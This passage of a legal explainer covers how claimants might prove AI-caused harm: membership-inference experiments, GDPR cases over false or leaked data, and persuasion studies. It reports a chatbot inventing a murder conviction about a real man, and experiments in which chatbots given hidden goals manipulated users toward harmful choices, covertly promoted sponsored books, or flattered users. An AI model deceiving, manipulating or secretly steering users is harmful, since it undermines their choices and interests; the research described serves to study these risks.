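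Planting a code can't help the caretaker now, because the article about him is already online. It could help a hospital or a support forum find out whether future models train on its pages. The expert would need the model's word probabilities, which a public chatbot usually doesn't display. A planted code also shows only that the page was in the training data, and the model may have learned a patient's secret from somewhere else.

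### Training the model with and without the text

*Counterfactual memorization* comes closest to proof that a training text caused an output. Researchers train several models with the text and several without it, and measure

average probability with the text − average probability without it.

This applies the but-for test to a document. If models trained with the newspaper article mentioned the caretaker's hospital stay in 12 per cent of answers, and models trained without it did so in 0.5 per cent, about 96 per cent of the disclosures would depend on the article.

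The but-for test's usual difficulty with two sufficient causes also applies here. If three websites copied the article, removing one copy might barely change the model's output, so each copy would seem harmless when tested separately. The experiment therefore has to remove every version of the story.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a large experiment of this kind on OLMo 2 1B. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin toss. They compared the resulting model with the original, which had seen the same data in the same order apart from these insertions.

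For their main results, they took 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted one document from each pair into the training data once. In 85.4 per cent of the pairs, the inserted document rose in probability more than its partner did. Training therefore had a real effect, but that effect was a poor guide to whether any single document had been inserted. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen documents, the test identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones, or 8.8 per cent with a refined calculation.

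How far a positive result can be trusted depends on how likely it already was that the document had been used in training. If half of the suspected documents had been used, 79 per cent of those flagged would be true positives. If only one in 500 had been, more than 99 per cent of those flagged would be false positives.

For scientific papers, detection rose with repetition, from 6 per cent after one exposure to 14 per cent after two, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Short posts from question-and-answer sites were easier to identify than papers, and with a separate threshold for them, the test found 52 per cent after a single exposure. This is somewhat encouraging for people whose secrets are in forum posts, although the test required a nearly identical model for comparison.

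In the same experiment, scientific papers that nobody had inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. That increase was larger than the effect of inserting a particular paper. An expert who compared two models without using matched documents could therefore mislead a court by mistaking the effect of training on other local news for the effect of training on the caretaker's article.

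Training is much easier to detect when several documents are tested together. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A newspaper has thousands of articles to test, whereas the caretaker may have only one.

He could almost never run such an experiment. The researchers could because the Allen Institute for AI had published OLMo 2's training data, the order in which the model saw it and the training recipe, and because they repeated only one stage of training for a small model. Companies keep this information about commercial models secret. Retraining one could also cost many millions of dollars, so a judge is unlikely to order it over one man's medical history.

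Searching the training data would cost far less than retraining the model, and his lawyer could request a search in discovery. The company should look for his name together with the hospital's, and for rewritten versions of the article as well as exact copies. Suppose it finds 40 copies, and the model gives the right hospital and year with web search off and no clues in the question. A court would then have good reason to conclude that the detail came from training, even though nobody had retrained the model. If the company finds no copies, the parent's chat history and the web pages retrieved that day become the more likely sources.

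## Proving harm from leaked or false personal data

In August 2024 a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself: "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" According to the output, his two sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and he had been sentenced to 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder a third son.

Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the gap between their ages is close to the one in the story. On 20 March 2025, noyb, a digital rights group in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

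noyb's complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies. The article requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict its use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to fine it. It did not ask for compensation or allege that anyone else had received the story.

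Holmen had made other searches that day. A search for his brother produced several different false stories, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb acknowledged that these searches could have influenced the answer about his children. The true details in that answer may therefore have come from training, earlier messages or luck. The accuracy claim doesn't depend on their source, because the answer also made false statements about an identifiable man.

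When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he got a template reply. The company later told the BBC it was reviewing noyb's complaint, which concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling him a murderer but argues that the false data may remain inside the model. When noyb complained in 2024 about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block data on certain prompts but not correct it.

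Neither complaint appears to have produced a decision. Norway's authority passed Holmen's complaint to the Irish authority because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. noyb had argued against this, noting that LinkedIn showed only 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer support. The last entry in noyb's record of the case dates from June 2025, and the case was still pending in late November 2026. The birth date complaint also went to Ireland and was pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

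### A breach without a reader

In a defamation suit, Holmen would have to show that the false statement reached someone other than him. The GDPR's accuracy rule covers everything a company does with personal data, including storing and using it, so producing a false sentence about him can breach the rule even if he is the only reader. A regulator also doesn't need evidence of damage, because the GDPR's articles on complaints and fines, unlike its article on compensation, do not require it, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Österreichische Post* (2023).

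Holmen therefore only has to prove that ChatGPT produced the output, that it describes him and that it is false. He has a permanent link to the conversation, and his sons are alive, which shows the output is false.

Because the duty to correct data depends partly on the purpose of the processing, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT produces probable text and warns users about errors. A task force of European data protection authorities disagreed in a preliminary report of May 2024. It thought users were likely to take outputs about people as fact, and that warnings were helpful but did not satisfy the accuracy rule. OpenAI's better argument is that no reasonable step would stop a model from ever inventing anything, though this argument is weaker once someone has reported a particular error.

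### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage". The claimant has to prove a breach of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between them, but not fault, because the company is liable unless it shows that it was in no way responsible.

*Österreichische Post* concerned Austria's postal company, which used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings from social and demographic data. It calculated that one man, called UI in the judgment, had a strong affinity with a certain party. It never shared this guess with anyone. UI reported great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, and claimed €1,000. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop, but the first two courts refused him compensation. The second held that his feelings were not serious enough to qualify under Austrian law.

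In May 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not entitle a person to compensation, but that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. UI still had to show that his feelings amounted to damage. His case resembles Holmen's because a statistical system generated a claim about a man and no outsider received it. Holmen could therefore argue that his distress at reading the output is damage, even if few people saw it.

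#### Fear of misuse

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which hackers had attacked Bulgaria's tax agency and the personal data of millions of people had appeared online. The Court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), explains that fear of misuse can itself be damage. The agency also had to prove that its security had been appropriate.

The next month the Court set a limit in a case against the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn. An employee had handed one customer's paperwork to another by mistake and recovered it within half an hour, apparently before anyone had read it. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not count as harm. In June 2024 it added that claimants must prove, not just assert, the fear and its negative consequences.

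Repeated testing could help show whether fear of a false output is well founded. Suppose three people a year ask ChatGPT about Holmen. If the murder story appears in one answer in 300, the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 1 per cent. If it appears in 40 per cent of answers, the chance is about 78 per cent. No court has set a figure, but only the first risk looks close to hypothetical.

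#### The Facebook scraping judgment

By October 2024 the Court had also held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can count as damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule the following month in *VI ZR 10/24* (2024).

Unknown people had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's contact-finding tool, which matched the numbers to profiles. In April 2021, the data of about 533 million users appeared online. The claimant had made his number visible only to himself but had kept a default setting that let anyone use it to find his profile. He sought at least €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne awarded nothing, partly because his lawyers had described his worries in stock phrases.

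The Federal Court held that loss of control is itself damage, even without misuse or distress. The claimant had quoted the leaked record word for word and explained that he had always chosen whom to give his number. The court did not require him to list those people. He also described fraudulent texts and emails, distrust of unknown callers and time spent dealing with the leak. The judges found his account detailed enough for a court to hear evidence on it, without deciding whether it was true. His complaint that Facebook had failed to notify him did not help his case, because that failure had not caused the damage he claimed.

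The judges saw no legal objection to awarding about €100 for the loss of control alone. They told the Cologne court, which had to rehear the case, to consider how sensitive the data were, how many people could obtain them, for how long, and whether the claimant could regain control. The effort of changing a phone number was one guide to the amount. The caretaker would have a stronger claim on these criteria, since health data are particularly sensitive and he can't change his medical history. Anyone who proves psychological harm beyond the usual inconvenience should also get more.

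#### Rulings since then

A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in which a bank employee sent a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person. The Court of Justice held that negative feelings such as annoyance can count as damage if the applicant proves them, and that the bank's degree of fault does not affect the amount of compensation. BRANDI's *Newsletter data protection 09/2025* (2025) covers a German case in which a debt collector reported a man to a credit register too early. The Federal Court accepted that damaged creditworthiness can be non-material damage.

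In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a man subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked for access to his data thirteen days later, and claimed €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician alleged that he did this systematically to collect compensation. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) explains that uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data can be damage, unless the claimant's own conduct was its determining cause. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into accusing them so that they can sue would probably fail. But the caretaker might have a claim if he asked a company whether it had trained a model on his medical history and it wrongly refused to answer.

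Even a company that answers a request may not know whether its training data includes information about a particular person. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a user in the Netherlands who asked OpenAI for all the personal data about him or her that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data had no index by person. It said it could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, and had found no match for this user's, but that such a search could not find everything about the user. Finding no match would tell the caretaker very little, because a newspaper article about his hospital stay would be unlikely to include his email address.

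#### What larger awards require

In October 2025 the EU's General Court awarded a Greek scientist €50,000 over a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office that suggested she was guilty of wrongdoing and contained enough detail to identify her. Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* reports that a professorship offer to her was withdrawn with explicit reference to the allegations, and that she had medical evidence of harm to her health. She failed to prove other damage to her career. The court did not accept that newspapers broke the causal chain by publishing her full name.

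The award came under separate rules for EU institutions, so it is a poor guide to what a company would pay. The same court had earlier awarded only €400 for an unlawful transfer of a person's data to the United States. That ruling was then under appeal, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*. The scientist's evidence is a better guide than the sum, and the caretaker would want a similar letter from his school and a doctor's record of his insomnia.

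No European court appears to have awarded compensation under Article 82 for a language model's output. In May 2025 the appeal court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After that ruling, a claimant can't assume that training on personal data is itself a breach.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

American federal courts start from a different rule. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a TransUnion credit report flagged him as a possible match for someone on a US government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them during the seven months at issue, and the parties had no record of reports sent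 on the other 6,332 in that period.

The Supreme Court held in 2021, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion sent out had suffered the concrete injury needed to claim damages over the alerts in federal court. The majority compared the remaining files to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had probably sent out more reports in other months, but the majority found this inference too weak.

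Holmen would struggle under this rule because he cannot name anyone else who read the story. An estimate that someone probably received it might fail for the same reason as the inference about the missing reports. He could point to his distress, since the Court left open whether emotional harm from knowing about a risk is enough. The 6,332 class members had not shown that they knew about the alerts. An imminent and substantial risk of future disclosure can also support a request for an injunction.

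The caretaker can more easily show a concrete injury, because a parent received the information and the Court recognised disclosure of private information as a traditional kind of harm. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, and some don't require a concrete injury of this kind.

### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

TransUnion could look up Ramirez's name and find the alert. A language model has no such entry for the caretaker, but its parameters, also called *weights*, may allow it to reproduce his medical history. European authorities disagree about whether this means the model contains his personal data.

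Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. Training breaks text into small pieces and stores mathematical relations between them, and the authority thought that these no longer identified anyone. On this view, a person can demand access to, or correction of, the system's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself. Unlawful training also would not by itself make using the model unlawful.

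The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, gave a different answer that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. A company that claims its model is anonymous should have documents to support the claim.

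The Board's approach fits the extraction experiments better, since some models reproduce phone numbers and addresses while others rarely do. But its opinion does not bind courts, and no ruling appears to have settled the question. The Court of Justice's nearest judgment, from September 2025, concerned comments that an EU body had passed to Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can identify the people. BRANDI's *Newsletter data protection 10/2025* (2025) explains that the body's duty to inform those people depended on its own position when it collected the comments. A company's access to its training text might therefore matter, as well as what a user can extract.

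Two copyright rulings of November 2025 also differed on whether a model stores copies of its training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which users could retrieve with simple requests. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the pictures it had trained on. The rulings conflict less than they might seem to, because the models and the evidence about them differed.

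If Hamburg is right, the caretaker has to base his claim on the output the parent received, or on the company's use of the article in training. If the weights contain his data, keeping the model may itself be a breach, and a successful extraction test is direct evidence of it. He could then complain before any parent asked about him, and demand that the company remove the data from the model.

The caretaker would still have to prove damage to get compensation. Allnutt and Becker think that to prove a loss of control, a claimant will arguably have to show that a third party accessed the data. The caretaker might therefore win an order to delete his data but receive little or no money. The dispute matters less to Holmen because, if ChatGPT invented the murders while composing its answer, the weights may contain his home town but no murder story that an engineer could find and delete.

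### From a leak to a provable loss

A claimant who wants more than a token sum needs evidence of what happened after the disclosure.

| Harm | Records to collect | Evidence that the output caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted calls or visits | Call logs, messages and doorbell footage, including some from before the output | Callers who explain where they got the number or address |
| Stalking | Police reports and the stalker's messages | The stalker's own chat log |
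| Fraud | Bank statements and the fraudulent application | Use of a detail that few other sources contain |
| Cost of moving or monitoring | Receipts, with a note of the reason for each expense | A specific threat shortly before the expense |
| Distress | Doctor's notes, prescriptions and sick leave | Notes from the time that mention the disclosure |

Mistakes in the data can help trace harm to an output. If an output gives a woman's old flat number and a stranger then turns up at that flat asking for her, few other sources could have sent him there. Ordinary spam is much harder to trace. If she received 5 unknown calls in the month before the output and 20 in the month after, the increase suggests a new cause, but that could be a leak from a shop. Asking each caller where they found her phone number could help identify the source.

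Spending money on protection doesn't prove that the danger was real. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that people cannot create a right to sue in federal court by paying to avoid a hypothetical harm. A receipt for a new lock is better evidence of real danger if the person bought the lock the day after receiving a threatening message.

A doctor's note can show when symptoms began, but the doctor often records their cause just as the patient described it. To prove that the disclosure harmed his health, the caretaker may also have to hand over psychiatric records containing more of what he wanted to keep secret. The company could use them to argue that his insomnia was part of an older illness. His lawyer should ask the court to keep the records confidential and to limit what he must hand over to a relevant period, starting early enough before the disclosure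 to show that he had been sleeping well.

### When the data were already public

In June 2025 The Guardian reported that WhatsApp's AI assistant had given a man looking for a train company's helpline the private number of James Gray, who had nothing to do with the railways. Meta replied that the number was publicly available on a website. That reply would have been weak if Gray had received many calls from train passengers, because they would not have looked for a helpline on his website. The website could easily have been the source of any sales calls, though.

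In European law, earlier exposure does not necessarily defeat the claim. In November 2025, Germany's Federal Court considered a leak from a music streaming service. Allnutt and Becker report that the court thought an earlier hack of the same data was irrelevant to whether the claimant had suffered damage. In the court's view, the hack could affect only the amount, because each new leak increases the loss of control. It is less clear whether a person can lose control of information they published themselves. In the United States, a claim over the disclosure of private facts usually fails if the facts were already public.

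A newspaper may have published the caretaker's history eleven years ago, though he did not publish it himself. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links to a page from searches for a person's name even if the page remains lawful. An answer that appears whenever a parent types his name exposes him more than an old article that almost nobody can find.

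He still has to show that the parent would not have learned about the hospital stay without the output. The newspaper's visitor statistics would help if they showed nobody had opened the article for years, and so would the parent's search history. Her question to the assistant may be the best evidence. If she asked only what year he started at the school, she was not looking for his medical history and would have had no reason to search the archive for it.

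## What experiments show about chatbots changing minds and decisions

The electrician who put his pension into a friend's restaurant has a record of his whole conversation with the chatbot, but that record can't show what he would have done without the conversation. A court may first want to know whether a chatbot can persuade anyone to make such a decision (general causation). Experiments are the best evidence on this because they can compare people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with similar people who didn't.

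### How an experiment shows cause

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, once at the start and again at the end. In between, most talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular view, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

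Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups are alike on average, even in unmeasured qualities such as stubbornness. The control group is needed because people may change a rating just by thinking about the subject for longer. In many experiments the control group chats about something harmless, which also rules out the possibility that any friendly conversation makes people more agreeable. If the persuaded group moves 12 points and the control group moves 2, the persuasion accounts for 10 points.

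When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The electrician may not need the effect to have lasted, since he invested during the conversation.

An average change of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. So an experiment can show that chatbots change minds without identifying whose minds they changed, and applying its result to a specific person requires further evidence.

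### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons that a person can weigh. Manipulation gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information, exploiting a bias or applying pressure through guilt or a false deadline. A financial adviser who talks a client into a poor investment would generally be persuading him if the figures were honest and manipulating him if they were invented. The researchers treat manipulation as a harm even when it fails, and ask separately whether it led to a decision against the person's interests.

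The electrician has a loss only if he made a bad decision, but how the chatbot persuaded him affects whether anyone is legally responsible for it. If the chatbot gave him fair reasons and he agreed with them, the company can argue that he made a free choice. That argument is much weaker if the chatbot made up the restaurant's profits. Consumer protection law also mostly targets practices that mislead or pressure people. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Regulators enforce the ban, and the Act doesn't create its own right to compensation.

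His lawyer can search the log line by line for manipulation. False figures and invented urgency are fairly easy to spot. An optimistic forecast that omits how often restaurants fail is harder to classify, because every sentence in it may be true.

### Opinions and beliefs

The best-known evidence that a chatbot's effect can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

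In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and three co-authors had 900 people hold short debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details and the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Without the details, it had no clear advantage over a human. The experiment measured opinions only immediately after the debate.

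Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbots did so by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

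None of these participants suffered a loss that a court would compensate, and many of those who gave up a conspiracy theory were presumably better off. The experiments help the electrician only by making it hard for a company to argue that text from a chatbot can't change an adult's settled view.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies by putting different instructions in the models' prompts. The most effective strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. A recent version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, borrowed from psychology and campaigning, did worse than the plain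 instruction.

Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. A model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the user's mind most. This added 2.3 points for open models and made a small one at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Personalization added only about 0.4 points, much less than one might expect from the debate experiment. The electrician therefore doesn't have to show that the chatbot used a profile of him to persuade him.

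Another experiment supports the importance of quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words and began almost immediately. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

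The methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments also made their claims less accurate. A model told to produce more and more facts may run out of true ones, so this result doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones. In the conspiracy experiment, a professional fact-checker found 127 of 128 sampled claims true, so a chatbot can persuade people without inventing facts.

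The loss of accuracy could still help a claimant, because a false statement is much easier to prove than undue influence. If the electrician's log contains 25 claims about restaurant profits, rents and failure rates, an expert can check them all in a day or two.

### Harmful choices

Most of this research measures opinions, but in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices with a right answer. They gave 233 adults three imaginary decisions each. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others chose how to cope with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

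Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first was neutral and had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden goal that awarded 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

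| Version of the chatbot | Financial: switched to a harmful option | Financial: preferred a harmful option at the end | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: preferred a harmful option at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% | 52% | 13% | 34% |
| Hidden goal | 61% | 85% | 42% | 63% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 60% | 84% | 41% | 60% |

The switching figures include people who moved from one harmful option to another. The end-of-conversation figures also include people who preferred a harmful option from the start and kept that preference.

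These are large differences, but the row for the neutral chatbot matters too. In the financial decisions, 28 per cent of choices got worse, or stayed bad in a new way, after a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to help. A claimant can't attribute those to manipulation. (The paper's abstract gives 36 per cent for this group, which would narrow the gap without closing it.)

A hidden goal was enough for the chatbot to influence participants, and adding the list of tactics made almost no difference. A lawyer who suspects manipulation should therefore ask for the system's instructions in discovery, even if the log contains no obvious tricks. Few participants seem to have noticed that the chatbot was influencing them. In the financial decisions, 13 per cent of those who used the version with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of influence in their comments afterwards, compared with 29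 per cent of those who used the version with tactics.

Nobody in this experiment spent any money, and the researchers explained the right answers at the end, so the results can't show whether the preferences would have lasted. Participants might also have taken more care with their own savings. But the researchers excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, some of whom may be easier to manipulate.

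#### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, using the model Gemini 3 Pro. In the financial studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. Gemini then argued for one of the funds, a goal that was hidden from participants. One version of Gemini was instructed to use manipulative techniques, and another was instructed not to deceive or invent anything. The control group read cards that made a one-sided case for one of the funds, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of biased reading.

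Among people who initially favoured the other fund, 65 per cent switched after talking to the manipulative version, 62 per cent after talking to the version with only a goal, and 35 per cent after reading the cards.

Participants could then keep a small extra bonus, $1 in the American version of the experiment, or stake it on their chosen investment strategy. They staked it 62 per cent of the time after the manipulative chatbot, 60 per cent after the chatbot with only a goal, and 52 per cent after the cards. This is evidence that a chatbot can affect what people do with money they believe is theirs. It is weaker evidence of harm, because some participants staked the bonus on the steady fund and the researchers ran no real investments.

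The results varied with the subject. When participants chose between two food supplements, the manipulative version changed the minds of 55 per cent of those who had preferred the other product, compared with 46 per cent for the cards and 41 per cent for the version with only a goal. In the health and public policy studies, talking to Gemini did not make people significantly more willing to give up part of their bonus. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A court should therefore be cautious about using an experiment on supplements, or on voters, as evidence about pensions.

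In the policy conversations, a second model found manipulative techniques in 30 per cent of replies from the manipulative version and 9 per cent from the version with only a goal, yet the two versions changed people's views about equally often. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those that maligned other people or cast doubt on outside sources. These are correlations, since the study did not assign the techniques at random. They suggest, though, that a guilt trip in the electrician's log would be better evidence of misconduct than of causation.

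### Choices with real consequences

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

| How participants found the book | Chose a sponsored book |
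|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 27% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 41% |

Only 22 per cent of those who used the openly promotional chatbot without labels said they noticed any bias. The warning and labels lowered sales of sponsored books by about six points, but this difference could be due to chance. The result may weaken a company's defence that it gave users a general disclaimer, although a label about sponsorship is not the same as a warning about errors. The five models in the experiment had similar effects, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

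The chatbots seldom lied. The tactics that best predicted that people would choose a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. Salvi and colleagues compare this to "selective neglect". A lawyer who checked only for false statements would miss these tactics, so the lawyer should also compare how much the chatbot wrote about each option.

The chatbots changed what people chose, but the experiment doesn't show that they left anyone worse off. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent in each group kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, about 5 per cent more of the participants in the persuasion groups gave theirs up.

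Chatbots can also persuade people to give money. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither ChatGPT's advice nor a human's changed how people split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some of the 572 participants served as advisers, and the rest chose how to split the prize, either alone or after talking with ChatGPT or a human adviser. The most likely explanation for the different results is that ChatGPT's role was to advise, while the fundraising AI's role was to get donations.

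### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

That difference matters a lot to the electrician, because he complains that his chatbot encouraged a plan he already had, and as far as anyone knows, nobody instructed it to promote a restaurant. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user *sycophancy*.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the effects of chatbot sycophancy on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision, including dividing an investment and forecasting the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Then they talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or decided without any chat.

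The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push these people apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it still left them no further apart than having no chat. The likely reason is that users learned something useful from the chatbot and allowed for the flattery.

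This study would strongly support a company defending itself against the electrician, but his expert could respond to it. The result is an average, and a chatbot that moderates most people's plans can still encourage a few people's worst ones. People who used AI less than once a week benefited less, and a retired electrician may be one of them. The effect was also larger when the chatbot gave more of the arguments against the user's leaning. If his log contains three weeks of reassurance and no serious warning, his conversation was unlike the average one in the experiment.

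### How far the results carry over to ordinary life

Most of these experiments pay participants to talk to a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use one for their own purposes. The participants, 3,160 registered voters in three US states, first used a specially built assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

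The secret arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, other participants had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, which moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret arguments had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open ones 21. Four in ten people in the secret group never encountered an argument about basic income. Even among those who encountered one because of the instructions, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because the arguments were short asides in conversations about something else.

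This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that a company changed their views by slanting a chatbot's everyday answers. It matters much less for the electrician, who raised the subject himself and kept returning to it. An earlier part of the same study is closer to his situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' opinions became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations compared with people who got a balanced account. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10.

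The other usual objections are that the conversations are short, the participants are volunteers and the stakes are low. Low stakes probably exaggerate the effects, because people change an opinion about basic income more easily than they give up a pension, and have less reason to consult a spouse or an accountant first. Volunteers may also guess what the researchers want and go along with it. Short conversations could instead understate the effects. Most lasted around ten minutes, and an effect might grow over three weeks as the user comes to trust the chatbot, although the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear growth.

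Part of this gap is permanent because ethics rules forbid experiments that would cause people severe and lasting harm, such as losing their savings. Evidence on such harm has to come from studies of real users, including those in distress, and these studies can't establish cause as clearly as experiments can.

The electrician's expert could still run an experiment closer to his case. Suppose 400 people of about his age each imagine having his pension and a friend with a restaurant. Half discuss the investment with the same model, starting with his own first question, and half discuss gardening with it. If 40 of the 200 who discussed the investment say they would invest the whole pension, against 20 of the others, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 17. Although the money would be imaginary and the conversations much shorter than his,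 the experiment would test an ordinary chatbot, without instructions to persuade, on the decision he made. He should commission it soon, because companies withdraw old models and the company could easily object to a result from a newer one.

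## From an average effect to one person's decision

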